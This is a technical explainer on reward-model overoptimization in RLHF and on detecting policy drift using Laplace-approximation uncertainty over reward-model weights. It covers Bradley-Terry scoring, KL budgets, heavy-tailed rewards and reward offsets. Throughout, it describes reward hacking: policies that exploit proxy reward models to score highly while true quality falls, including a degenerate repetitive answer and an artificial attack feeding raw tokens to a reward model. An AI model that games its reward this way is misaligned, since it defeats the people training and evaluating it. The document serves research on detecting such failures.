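# Detecting when a policy drifts outside its reward model's region of competence

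## What a reward model can judge, and how a policy leaves that range

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, which should be higher for responses people would prefer. Developers train it on a limited number of judgments from people or another model, then use it in place of those judges because it can score millions of responses in the time a person needs for a few. They use the scores to improve a second network, called the policy, which is the language model that writes the responses.

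As a policy improves, its responses drift away from those the reward model was trained on, and at some point the scores may stop tracking quality. One proposed way to detect this uses the fact that many settings of the reward model's weights would fit the same judgments about equally well. Engineers can keep a probability distribution over those settings, called a weight posterior, and treat a wide spread of scores for one response as a sign that the reward model can't judge it reliably. To evaluate this method, we need to understand what the reward model can judge and how a policy leaves that range.

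### From comparisons to a score

The judgments usually come as comparisons. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) illustrates the format with a record from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on chatbot answers. A user asks whether the chatbot knows who the South African president is. One model replies "Jacob Zuma", who had left office. Another names Cyril Ramaphosa and suggests checking a recent source, and the user prefers that answer. The record includes the prompt, the two responses and which one the user preferred, but not how much better it was or why.

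To get from winners to numbers, reward modeling borrows a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons. It makes the chance that response A beats response B depend only on the gap between their rewards:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

If two responses have equal rewards, each has an even chance of being preferred. A lead of one point gives the higher-scoring response a 73 percent chance, and a lead of three points gives it a 95 percent chance. Training adjusts the weights to make the recorded winners as probable as possible by minimizing the average of −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)). The network is usually a pretrained language model with its word-predicting output layer replaced by a small head that produces one number.

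The formula uses only the difference between two responses' rewards, so comparisons provide information only about such differences, as Liu and colleagues stress. Adding five points to the reward of every response to a prompt would change no prediction. The absolute level of a reward therefore means little, and an error bar around a single reward can include uncertainty about an offset that no comparison could determine.

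Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then trains the policy to write responses that score well. The standard objective subtracts a charge for moving away from the starting policy π₀:

average reward − τ · KL(π ‖ π₀).

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over responses written by the new policy π, of the logarithm of how much more likely each response has become. It is zero when nothing has changed, and its unit is the nat when the logarithms are natural. The constant τ sets how strongly KL is penalized. The exact solution multiplies each response's starting probability by e^(r/τ) and rescales, so a low τ concentrates probability on the highest-scoring responses, whether or not they deserve their scores. In practice, an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) moves toward that solution in small steps.

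Best-of-n sampling is cheaper and leaves the policy's weights alone. It draws n responses from the starting policy and keeps the one with the highest reward. The responses that survive follow a new distribution, and the usual formula for how far it lies from the old one is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, sampled 12,500 responses per prompt. For n = 12,500, the formula gives a KL divergence of 9.43 − 1.00, or about 8.4 nats. Restricting the original policy to a set of responses with a total probability of 1 in 4,600 would produce the same divergence.

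That figure is an upper bound on the true KL, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*. Much of the literature had treated the formula as exact. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Selection can at most make the better output certain, which gives a KL of log 2, or 0.69 nats, but the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is accurate when repeats among the n samples are unlikely, roughly when n² times the probability of the most likely response is far below one. Long free-form answers easily meet that condition, but a question with a one-line answer, such as the one about the South African president, may not, and the true drift can then be well below 8.4 nats.

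### The region of competence

Suppose there is a better measure of response quality than the reward model, such as careful human evaluation or, in experiments, a larger model. Researchers call this measure the gold reward, and they call the score that the policy optimizes the proxy reward. A comparison is wrong when the proxy reward ranks two responses to the same prompt in the opposite order from the gold reward. The region of competence is the set of prompt-response pairs on which the reward model's comparisons are wrong no more often than a stated tolerance, say one in ten.

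A reward model gets any single comparison right or wrong, so how often it is right depends on how the comparisons are drawn. Its competence is therefore defined over a population of responses. The relevant population is the current policy's responses, which keep changing.

This region overlaps with the range of the training data, but each contains responses that the other lacks. Suppose that every training response was plain prose, and that the policy starts answering in tables. The reward model must now compare a table naming Ramaphosa with a table naming Zuma. Both are out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the training data, but the reward model will still order them correctly if it has learned to detect whether the name is right. Reinforcement learning would hardly work if reward models were competent only within the range of their training data, because the policy begins to leave the starting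 distribution with its first update.

The opposite case, in which a reward model misjudges a familiar-looking response, is worse. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the example of training data in which longer answers tend to be better because informative answers tend to be long. A reward model can learn to score length. It may then rate a repetitive answer above a shorter one that says more, even when the repetitive answer is of ordinary length and made of ordinary sentences. A detector that only checked whether responses resembled the training data would miss this error.

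A response's distance from the reward model's training data is still informative on average. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a survey covering mathematics and similar tasks, reports that many reward models degrade when the subject, difficulty or format of the reasoning shifts. This is a reason to be suspicious of unfamiliar responses in general, but it is weak evidence about any particular one.

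A weakness of the definition is that it counts all wrong comparisons equally, even though they affect optimization differently. According to *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), reward hacking becomes possible when a bad response scores higher than the best one. A bad response with a middling score can instead slow the policy's improvement by keeping it near that response for a while. Two reward models with the same error rate may therefore differ greatly in how well they work as optimization targets.

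### What a warning would have to promise

A reward model's prediction can be uncertain for two reasons. Suppose it gives response A a 50 percent chance of beating response B. The training data may contain ample evidence that the two are equally good, in which case people would keep splitting evenly however many were asked. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from real disagreement or noise in the judgments. Or the data may contain so little evidence that A's reward could as easily be three points higher than B's as three points lower. Those gaps correspond to 95 and 5 percent chances that A wins, which also average to 50 percent. This is epistemic uncertainty, which more comparisons would resolve and which a posterior over the model's weights is meant to represent.

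Aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the labels, can be large. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a 70-billion-parameter gold model to label 300,000 pairs of responses, once by always choosing the response with the higher gold reward and once by drawing the winner at random with Bradley-Terry probabilities. The random draw reversed 33.6 percent of the labels, so even someone who knew the gold reward perfectly would have mispredicted a third of the noisy labels. An alarm triggered by predicted preferences near 50 percent would go off constantly on such data, mostly for pairs of similar quality, where a mistake matters little.

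Suppose a signal gives, for every comparison, the probability that the reward model has it wrong. The signal is calibrated if, for example, the reward model is wrong on about 10 percent of the comparisons to which the signal assigns 10 percent. Checking this on held-out data from the starting policy is routine. A drift signal also has to stay calibrated on the current policy's responses at every stage of optimization, including responses that were selected because this reward model scored them highly. It has to do this without access to the gold reward, because anyone who had the gold reward wouldn't need the signal.

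Calibration alone would not make the signal useful, because the signal also needs discrimination, the ability to rank wrong judgments above right ones. A signal that reported the average error rate for every comparison would start out perfectly calibrated, but it would never mark one comparison as riskier than another. Discrimination without calibration can still sort responses by risk, but it gives no principled way to set a threshold. Even a signal with both properties would measure only whether the reward model matches what the labelers would have said. Gao and colleagues list the gap between labels and actual human intent as a separate source of overoptimization, and a posterior that takes the labels as its evidence cannot detect that gap.

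### The overoptimization curves

People had often seen policies exploit reward models before 2022, but nobody had measured the effect carefully, because doing so takes many human labels. Gao and colleagues replaced the human labelers with a 6-billion-parameter reward model and defined its score as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred, and held back a tenth of the pairs for validation. They trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the rest. Then they optimized a policy against each proxy, using best-of-n and PPO with no KL penalty, and tracked its score from both the proxy and the 6-billion-parameter model.

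The proxy reward kept climbing while the gold reward rose, peaked and fell. This is overoptimization. Writing d for the square root of the KL from the starting policy, they found that two formulas fit the gold reward R:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

In both formulas, α determines how much real improvement optimization produces early on, and β determines how quickly the returns diminish and turn negative. The best-of-n curve is a parabola that peaks at d = α/(2β). The gain returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and declines more slowly, reaching zero at about 7.4 times the KL of its peak. It has an infinite slope at the origin, so it cannot be right there, as the authors acknowledge. They proposed the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats),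 and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats).

The coefficients α and β matter here because they may reflect different causes. If the proxy reward were the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, and the gold reward were also normal, selecting for a high proxy score would partly select for favorable noise. The gold reward would rise more slowly than the proxy, by the factor Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise)), but it would never fall. Such noise can therefore explain a disappointing α but not the decline in gold reward. Gao and colleagues expect β to come mostly from out-of-distribution failure, where a relation that held in the training data stops holding. If this interpretation is right, a drift alarm should detect the effect that β measures, and β falls smoothly as proxies get larger because larger proxies are more robust. The interpretation is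 plausible, but it rests on a fitted coefficient from experiments with noise-free labels. Gao and colleagues also caution that the models of the time were too weak to manipulate a reward model strategically, so the curves could break down for stronger models.

At the far end of such a curve, a policy's responses can be absurd. Yang and colleagues show a policy, after long RLHF training, responding to a request for an example of a company that gives back to the community. It repeats the same few words about ensuring compliance, integrity and quality in slightly different order. The proxy reward model scored the response 7.1 and the gold model scored it −0.9. The absolute level of a reward is arbitrary, so the eight-point difference should not be taken as the size of the error. The trend is more informative, because the gold reward fell steeply after a few thousand training steps while the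 proxy reward kept rising. A drift signal should at least catch a response like this, which any reader would spot at once, but a padded yet presentable answer is harder to catch.

The rise and fall in gold reward has also appeared well beyond the original setting. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) studied methods that train the policy directly on the comparisons, with no separate reward model. They used GPT-4's verdicts as the gold measure, and the reinforcement learning formula fit there too, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in d fit about as well, so the exact formula looks less robust than the rise and fall itself.

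### Why distance from the starting policy is a poor gauge

All these curves have KL, or its square root, on the horizontal axis. KL compares two policies, and its definition does not include the reward model. At the same KL, a better proxy has less error than a small one, which is what the falling β describes. A simple drift alarm that stops optimization when KL gets large therefore does not account for differences between reward models.

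Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for the same amount of optimization or overoptimization, so a KL budget tuned on one method would be unreliable for the other. A policy can change in ways that don't affect reward, which raises KL harmlessly, and a small, well-targeted change can alter behavior a great deal while barely raising KL. In their runs, the KL penalty did not change the gold reward at any given KL, so it had roughly the same effect as stopping early, although they suspected that this result was sensitive to training settings.

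*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a formal version of the remark about well-aimed changes. It models the proxy reward as true utility plus a heavy-tailed error, meaning that the probability of extreme errors falls more slowly than any exponential. Some policies then have arbitrarily high average proxy reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting policy, but no more true utility than that policy.

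If a policy learns to produce responses scoring above a high threshold t with probability c/t, its average reward rises by roughly c or more. Its KL divergence from the starting policy is about c/t times the logarithm of the factor by which those responses have become more likely. Suppose c = 10 and the starting policy exceeds t with probability 1/t³. At t = 1,000, the new policy produces such responses 1 percent of the time, up from once in a billion, and the KL is about 0.15 nats. At t = 1,000,000, the KL is about 0.0003 nats, for at least the same gain in average reward. If the starting probability were e^(−t) instead, the KL would be around 10 nats at either threshold.

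Conversely, when the reward model's error is light-tailed and independent of true utility, and utility is unbounded, weakening the KL penalty increases true utility without limit. An alarm based on KL divergence is therefore unreliable, because a policy can fail completely at a very small KL or succeed at a very large one, depending on the error's distribution, which KL does not measure.

How far this applies to real reward models is less clear. Kwa and colleagues sampled scores from two open reward models and found them mostly consistent with light tails. They also searched for token sequences with abnormally high reward. A policy that used the best of these 1 percent of the time would have had a KL divergence of more than 13 nats and gained less than 0.03 points of reward. By their theorem, the decline that Gao and colleagues observed should not have occurred if error was light-tailed and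 independent of utility. Kwa and colleagues favor the explanation that error and utility are not independent, because whatever inflates the proxy score also tends to make the response worse. They do not rule out that OpenAI's reward models had heavier tails, or that a better search would find heavy tails in the open models. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) has since analyzed the problem formally without assuming independence.

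Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*. They agree that common open reward models look light-tailed on familiar prompts, so they made the tails heavy artificially, raising each reward to a power of up to ten while keeping its sign. Under a KL penalty, the gold reward then rose and collapsed. The transformation preserves the order of any two rewards, so the modified reward model made exactly the same comparisons as the original, including the same errors. Its region of competence, defined by comparison error, was unchanged, but optimizing against it gave a much worse outcome. A bound on comparison error is evidently only part of what makes a reward safe to optimize.

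In a second experiment, which did not alter the tails, a policy was trained to attack an open 8-billion-parameter reward model by feeding it raw token numbers without the prompt. Heavy tails still appeared, and under the KL penalty the attacked reward kept rising while an outside reward model's score rose and then fell. The set-up is artificial, but it shows that a reward model that looks light-tailed on ordinary text can have a heavy tail on inputs an optimizer might find. Replacing KL with a Rényi divergence, which penalizes the policy more for making individual responses vastly more likely, prevented the collapse in both experiments.

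A KL penalty is still useful because it limits how far the policy can drift. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes it as a last-resort hedge that does not fix the faulty proxy. The same paper notes that some recent large-scale training of reasoning models drops the penalty. One of its examples used rule-based rewards, so there was no learned reward model whose range the policy could leave. When a learned reward model does supply the signal, dropping the penalty removes even this crude limit.

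A KL budget is more meaningful when it takes the reward model's training data into account. Aouad and colleagues derive a limit on the gain in gold reward that grows like the square root of min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget. Past K ≈ log M, the limit stops rising however far the policy moves. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and the peak gold reward closely followed the predicted √log M, with an R² of 0.992 for their smallest proxy. Plain log M reached 0.990, so the exact shape remains open, but growth in proportion to M or √M fit far worse. In the formula, that 500-fold increase in data raises the limit by a factor of only about 1.4.

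More data of the same kind may not be enough. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats overoptimization as a mismatch between the starting policy's responses, on which the reward model trains, and the current policy's responses, which it has to score. It finds that standard RLHF may miss the best policy even with unlimited training data. If a network cannot match the true reward everywhere, training fits it to the reward where the data lie, and the policy then moves away from those data. A posterior over the reward model's weights may not reveal this drift, because epistemic uncertainty is by definition the part that more data would reduce, and an error that remains with unlimited data need not show up in it.

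## From a posterior over weights to an error bar on a reward

By Bayes' rule, the weight posterior gives each setting θ of the reward model's weights a probability in light of the comparisons D:

P(θ | D) ∝ P(D | θ) · P(θ).

The likelihood, P(D | θ), is the probability of the recorded winners under a reward model with weights θ. With the Bradley-Terry formula, it is the product of σ(r(winner) − r(loser)) over all pairs. The prior, P(θ), describes which weights were plausible before any comparisons were collected. It is usually a Gaussian centered on zero with the same variance, 1/λ, for every weight. Here λ is the prior precision, and a large λ means a strong assumption that the weights are small.

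To turn this product into probabilities, we have to divide it by its total over every possible setting of millions of weights, which nobody can compute. The Laplace approximation avoids the problem by replacing the posterior with a Gaussian. *Laplace Redux* (Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues, 2021) traces the idea to the eighteenth century and its use in neural networks to David MacKay. It argues that the method needs less computation and is more accurate than its reputation suggests.

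### The Laplace approximation

The derivation starts from the negative logarithm of likelihood times prior. Apart from a constant, this is

L(θ) = −Σ log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)) + (λ/2)‖θ‖².

The sum is the ordinary reward-modeling loss, and the second term is weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights. Training with weight decay therefore already searches for the most probable weights, θ̂. Developers can apply the method after training, even to a reward model that someone else built.

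Near θ̂, a quadratic approximates L:

L(θ) ≈ L(θ̂) + ½ (θ − θ̂)ᵀ H (θ − θ̂).

There is no first-order term because the slope is zero at a minimum. The matrix H, called the Hessian, contains the second derivatives of L, which measure how sharply the loss curves in each direction. The posterior is proportional to e^(−L), and the exponential of a negative quadratic is a Gaussian, so

θ ~ N(θ̂, H⁻¹).

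The posterior is narrow where the loss curves steeply, because a small change in the weights would make the recorded winners much less probable. If the loss is nearly flat, the weights could change a lot without making the fit much worse, so the posterior is wide. With a single weight and a curvature of 25, the posterior variance would be 1/25 and the standard deviation 0.2.

The exact Hessian of a neural network can have negative curvature in some directions, which would imply negative variances. Practitioners therefore usually substitute the Gauss-Newton matrix for the part that comes from the data. For Bradley-Terry comparisons this gives

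H = λI + Σ p(1 − p) · d dᵀ,

where d is the gradient of a pair's reward difference with respect to the weights, and p is the predicted probability that the winner wins. No term in the sum can be negative. As *FSP-Laplace* (2024) explains, this is the exact curvature for a network that one has replaced with its linear approximation around θ̂.

The factor p(1 − p) determines how much each comparison constrains the weights. It is 0.25 for a predicted toss-up, about 0.2 when the winner leads by one point, and below 0.05 when the lead is three points. A comparison whose predicted outcome is nearly certain therefore adds little to H.

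In practice, training also may not stop at the minimum of L that the derivation assumes. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2023) used no weight decay and applied the approximation to checkpoints saved every 1,000 training steps. The method ignores any slope that remains at a checkpoint. It also describes only the neighborhood of one solution, so very different weights that fit equally well contribute nothing to the error bar.

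### From weights to a reward

A distribution over weights becomes useful once it implies a distribution over rewards. The standard route is to linearize the network, which means treating the reward as a straight-line function of the weights near θ̂:

r_θ(x, y) ≈ r_θ̂(x, y) + gᵀ(θ − θ̂).

Here g is the gradient of the reward for prompt x and response y, listing how fast the reward would change as each weight changed. A linear function of Gaussian weights is itself Gaussian. Its mean is the ordinary reward, and its variance is

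s² = gᵀ H⁻¹ g.

This is the predictive variance, and its square root s is the error bar. The error bar is large when the reward depends strongly on combinations of weights that the comparisons constrained only weakly.

An alternative is to draw weights from the posterior, run the network with each draw and measure how much the rewards vary. Daxberger and colleagues report that this can work poorly with Gauss-Newton curvature. The explanation they cite is that the curvature belongs to the linearized network, while the sampled weights go into the original one. Predicting with the linearized network removes this mismatch, but it needs a gradient for every response. *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* (2025) names this backward pass at test time as a limitation of the method. The extra computation matters more than usual for a reward model, because reinforcement learning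 may require millions of scores.

### A linear last layer and two features

The cheapest version treats only the last layer as uncertain. The rest of the network turns each prompt and response into a list of features z, and the reward is θᵀz. The gradient g is then just z, so linearization is exact and no backward pass is necessary. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models, includes this version as a Bayesian linear head:

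H = λI + Σ p(1 − p)(z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ

s = √(zᵀ H⁻¹ z),

where z⁺ and z⁻ are the features of the preferred and rejected responses. With 4,096 features, H has about 17 million entries, which a computer can invert without trouble.

Consider a reward model with only two features. Feature one measures how specific an answer is, and feature two measures how much of it consists of tables. The prior precision is 1. There are 100 training pairs, and in each the responses differ by 1 in feature one and by nothing in feature two, because every answer was plain prose. Suppose that the more specific answer won 73 of the comparisons. The best-fit weight on feature one is then about 0.95, and the weight on feature two stays at its prior mean of zero. Each pair has a curvature weight of 0.2, so the data add 100 × 0.2 × 1² = 20 to the first diagonal entry of H and nothing to the second:

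H = diag(21, 1).

A response with features (1, 0) has a reward of 0.95 and a standard deviation of √(1/21), or 0.22. It lies along the direction that all 100 comparisons tested. The standard deviation under the prior was 1, so the data have removed most of the uncertainty.

A response with features (1, 3) has the same predicted reward, 0.95, but a standard deviation of √(1/21 + 9/1), or 3.0. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from feature two, the tables. The training pairs contain no information about whether tables are good or bad, so the weight on feature two keeps its prior variance of 1, and a feature value of 3 multiplies that variance by 9. The error bar is 14 times as wide even though the predicted reward is unchanged, which is how a drift alarm should behave.

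A response with features (4, 0) has a reward of 3.8 and a standard deviation of √(16/21), or 0.87. Its features are four times those of (1, 0), so its reward and error bar are also four times as large. The calculation assumes that reward is linear in specificity, so that the fourth unit is worth as much as the first. If answers stop improving after the second unit, the true error could far exceed 0.87 without any change in the computed error bar.

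The error bar also changes the predicted preference. Averaging the Bradley-Terry probability over a Gaussian reward gap with mean μ and standard deviation s gives approximately

σ(μ / √(1 + πs²/8)).

We can compare each response with a plain one at (0, 0), which has a reward of zero and no uncertainty in this model. Without error bars, the formula gives (1, 0) and (1, 3) the same 72 percent chance of winning. With error bars, (1, 0) stays at 72 percent while (1, 3) falls to 61 percent. The denominator is always positive, so this adjustment can weaken a predicted preference but cannot reverse it. A well-measured gap of 0.44 points would also give 61 percent, so a drift signal should use s itself, not the adjusted probability.

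*RewardUQ* drops the p(1 − p) weights in practice. Its Bayesian head follows earlier work on choosing which comparisons to label next, where keeping the weights would mean recalculating the whole sum after every update. In the example, dropping them changes H to diag(101, 1), which shrinks the error bar on (1, 0) from 0.22 to 0.10 and leaves the one on (1, 3) at 3.0. Developers could undo this distortion by raising the prior precision and then rescaling every error bar, but only if all pairs had equal weights. When the weights differ, this correction fails because a comparison with an obvious winner now counts as much as a close one.

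### What the prior precision does

The prior precision has little effect on the error bars where data are plentiful, but almost entirely determines them where data are missing. The table shows the three standard deviations recomputed with the best-fit weights held fixed.

| Prior precision λ | Response (1, 0) | Response (1, 3) | Response (4, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 9.5 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 0.22 | 3.0 | 0.87 |
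| 10 | 0.18 | 0.97 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 0.09 | 0.31 | 0.37 |

Once the prior precision λ exceeds 30, the response full of tables has a smaller error bar than the very specific one. λ therefore affects discrimination as well as calibration, since it can change which of two responses looks riskier.

One way to choose λ is to maximize the marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the training data averaged over the prior. *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) describes this as a common choice, although for deep networks the marginal likelihood is itself only an approximation. Up to terms without λ, its logarithm under the Laplace approximation is

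(D/2) log λ − (λ/2)‖θ̂‖² − ½ log det H,

where D is the number of weights. If λ is too large, the fitted weights look implausible under the prior. If it is too small, the prior wastes probability on weights that fit badly. The calculation needs no validation data.

In the two-feature example, the best value of λ is about 1.06, close to the assumed 1. It depends only on feature one, because for feature two the prior contributes ½ log λ and the Hessian contributes −½ log λ, which cancel. Yet λ sets the error bar on a response full of tables. The method in effect assumes that an untested feature matters about as much as the tested one turned out to. That is a reasonable guess, but we can't check it against the training data.

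Developers can also choose λ to maximize the likelihood of held-out comparisons. Daxberger and colleagues note that in earlier work this tended to leave the approximation overconfident on outliers. The remedy was to add a set of out-of-distribution examples and favor values of λ that make predictions on them uncertain. For a reward model, this requires guessing what the policy will eventually write. If developers guess wrong, the error bars may be wide for the unfamiliar responses they anticipated but too narrow for the ones the policy writes.

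### Laplace-LoRA

A posterior over only the linear last layer's weights leaves out uncertainty about the features. Covering every weight of a 7-billion-parameter model would require a matrix with 7 billion rows and 7 billion columns. Laplace-LoRA (Yang et al., 2023) covers only the weights that low-rank adaptation trains.

LoRA keeps each original weight matrix W₀ fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so the layer computes W₀a + BAa for an input a. A 4,096-by-4,096 matrix has almost 17 million weights, but an adapter of rank 8 has about 65,000. Yang and colleagues used about 6 million adapter weights across Llama 2 7B, an open language model from Meta. Storing a full Hessian for these weights would still take roughly 144 terabytes at four bytes per entry, so they approximated it further.

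Their approximation is Kronecker-factored curvature, or KFAC. For a single example, the gradient of a layer's weight matrix is the outer product of the layer's input a and the gradient b at its output. The layer's curvature block is therefore a sum over examples of Kronecker products of aaᵀ and bbᵀ, in which every entry of one matrix multiplies every entry of the other. KFAC averages aaᵀ and bbᵀ separately and then takes a single Kronecker product of the averages, which would be exact if inputs and output gradients were independent. It also assumes zero curvature between layers, so it ignores any trade-off between weights in different layers.

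For a LoRA matrix, one of the two factors is only 8 by 8 at rank 8, but the other is 4,096 by 4,096, as large as the weight matrix that LoRA avoids training. Yang and colleagues keep only the leading directions of this large factor. They add new vectors one at a time and discard all but the top few directions after each addition, so they never store the full factor in memory. With a LoRA rank of 4 and ten directions kept, the matrix left to invert for each adapter layer is 40 by 40.

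The resulting variance has an intuitive form:

s² = ‖g‖²/λ − (the reduction due to the data).

In the two-feature example, the comparisons reduce the variance of response (4, 0) from its prior value of 16 to 0.76, but reduce that of response (1, 3) only from 10 to 9.05. Every direction that the low-rank factor discards keeps its prior variance, so for a given λ, truncation can only widen the error bars.

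The formula also caps the error bar at ‖g‖/√λ. A response that barely activates the adapter weights has a small gradient g, so it gets a narrow error bar no matter how much it differs from the training data.

Yang and colleagues found that computing the curvature used 1 to 5 percent more memory than ordinary LoRA fine-tuning, and they estimate that it adds about 1 percent more time if it runs once at the end. On question-answering tasks, the method sharply reduced overconfidence. A simpler version that kept only the diagonal of the curvature, treating all weights as independent, did not give consistent improvements.

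It is less clear how much the approximation weakens drift detection. Daxberger and colleagues compared curvature structures on a small image network trained on pictures of clothing, measuring how well the network's uncertainty separated those pictures from images of handwritten characters. On a score where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the full Gauss-Newton matrix scored 0.876, KFAC 0.836 and the diagonal 0.832. KFAC matched the full matrix in accuracy and took half the prediction time, so they consider it a good compromise. For detection, though, KFAC lost most of the full matrix's advantage over the diagonal. The experiment used three random seeds and a network far smaller than any language model, so it gives a reason to test KFAC on reward models but does not show how well KFAC would perform on them.

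*Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of Bayesian LoRA methods, classes Laplace-LoRA as post-hoc because it starts from a finished adapter, whereas online methods learn the posterior during fine-tuning. The post-hoc approach suits reward models because it adds an error bar without changing the score. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Yang and colleagues) applied Laplace-LoRA to a 70-million-parameter proxy reward model, using the Bradley-Terry formula as the likelihood. For each prompt and response, this produced a Gaussian centered on the usual reward, with its own variance. The variance describes uncertainty about a single response's reward, and comparisons do not fully determine that reward.

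### The constant that comparisons leave undetermined

Even unlimited comparisons cannot determine the offset C(x) shared by the rewards of all responses to a prompt x, and this offset can differ from one prompt to the next. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal et al., 2023) points out that the minimum or median of several reward models' scores is therefore meaningless unless the models happen to use the same offsets. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu et al., 2025) goes further and calls the uncertainty of a single reward ill-defined.

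Suppose feature two in the two-feature example now describes the prompt, such as its length, instead of the use of tables. Both responses in a training pair answer the same prompt, so their difference in feature two is always zero. H is still diag(21, 1), and its second diagonal entry would still be 1 after a million comparisons. The posterior is meant to represent reducible uncertainty, but it therefore contains a component that no number of comparisons can reduce.

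Take a prompt with a feature value of 3 and two responses to it, A at (1, 3) and B at (0, 3). Each has a standard deviation of 3.0, which suggests that the reward model cannot judge either one. Their difference is (1, 0), however, and the variance of the difference is

Var(r_A − r_B) = Var(r_A) + Var(r_B) − 2 Cov(r_A, r_B) = 9.05 + 9 − 18 = 0.05,

which gives a standard deviation of 0.22. The shared uncertainty appears in both rewards and cancels. When feature two measured tables, the comparison between (1, 3) and (1, 0) had a difference of (0, 3) and a standard deviation of 3.0, because the reward model had no basis for ranking the two. An alarm on single rewards would go off equally in both cases, although the reward model is ignorant in only one of them.

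The shared part can also hide real differences between responses. On the same prompt, a third response at (4, 3) has a standard deviation of 3.12, barely above A's 3.01. Without the prompt feature, the values would be 0.87 and 0.22, which are easier to separate with a threshold.

Combining separate error bars on the rewards for A and B makes the interval for A's chance of beating B much too wide. *RewardUQ* calculates the upper end of that interval by comparing the top of A's reward interval with the bottom of B's, and the lower end by doing the reverse. With reward intervals of one standard deviation, A's chance of beating B would run from under 1 percent to over 99.9 percent. An interval of one standard deviation around the difference between the rewards gives a range of 67 to 76 percent.

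Measurements on real reward models show how large the shared part can be. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024), in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, trained ten reward models independently on the same data with the same settings. They scored RewardBench, a public benchmark of preferred and rejected responses, on a scale from 1 to 20. For each input they calculated the variance across the ten models, first for the preferred response's reward and then for its lead over the rejected response. These are the averages:

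| RewardBench subset | Variance of one reward | Variance of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 4.22 | 2.37 |
| Chat-Hard | 4.95 | 0.80 |
| Safety | 5.56 | 1.56 |
| Reasoning | 4.71 | 0.09 |

If the errors on two responses were independent and equally large, the variance of the difference would be double that of one reward, or about 9.4 for Reasoning. The actual variance was 0.09, so almost all of the disagreement there was shared between the two responses. Chat has the lowest variance for a single reward but the highest for the difference, so an alarm based on single rewards would have ranked it the safest subset even though the models disagreed most about its comparisons.

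The Reasoning figure needs some caution because two nearly identical responses get nearly identical rewards from any model, which keeps the variance of their difference small even if the models disagree about which is better. The table does not include the average size of the leads, so we cannot rule this out. The spread also comes from separately trained models rather than a Laplace posterior, but the free constant affects both.

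Banerjee and colleagues also show why optimization does not need the constant C(x). A policy's probabilities over the responses to a prompt add up to one, both before and after training, so C(x) adds the same amount to the average reward of the starting policy and the new policy. Subtracting the starting policy's average from the new policy's gives the estimated improvement and cancels C(x). The uncertainty of that estimate therefore depends only on reward differences between responses to the same prompt.

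### Centering the rewards or comparing pairs directly

Eisenstein and colleagues remove the freedom by adding a small term to the training loss:

η · (r(winner) + r(loser))².

This term pushes the two rewards in each pair toward opposite values, so every reward model in a group settles on roughly the same constant. *RewardUQ* uses it for its ensembles, which are groups of separately trained models, and warns that an ensemble's standard deviation can become misleadingly large without it. The paper defines its Bayesian linear head without the term.

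Suppose that all 100 training pairs in the example consist of one response at (1, 3) and another at (0, 3), and that η is 0.01. The extra curvature reduces the standard deviation of each response's reward from 3.0 to 0.37, while that of the difference stays at 0.22. With a very large η, the single-response value would approach 0.11, half that of the difference. An error bar on a centered reward therefore depends on a training setting unrelated to how well the reward model judges responses.

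Centering is easy to add and leaves one score per response, so it works with existing training code. But if a new prompt has a property that no training prompt had, that property still brings in the prior variance, even if the reward model could rank the responses correctly. Centering also gives two excellent answers to one prompt the same average reward as two terrible answers to another, so the score does not measure absolute quality.

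Xu and colleagues use a pairwise model that reads the prompt and both responses together and estimates the difference in reward, rather than scoring each response separately. This turns the task into ordinary classification, with no constant left over. To get the covariance, they again add a prior term to a sum of feature products weighted by p(1 − p) and invert the result, but the features now describe a pair. They train on every pair in both orders to keep the order of the responses from affecting the result.

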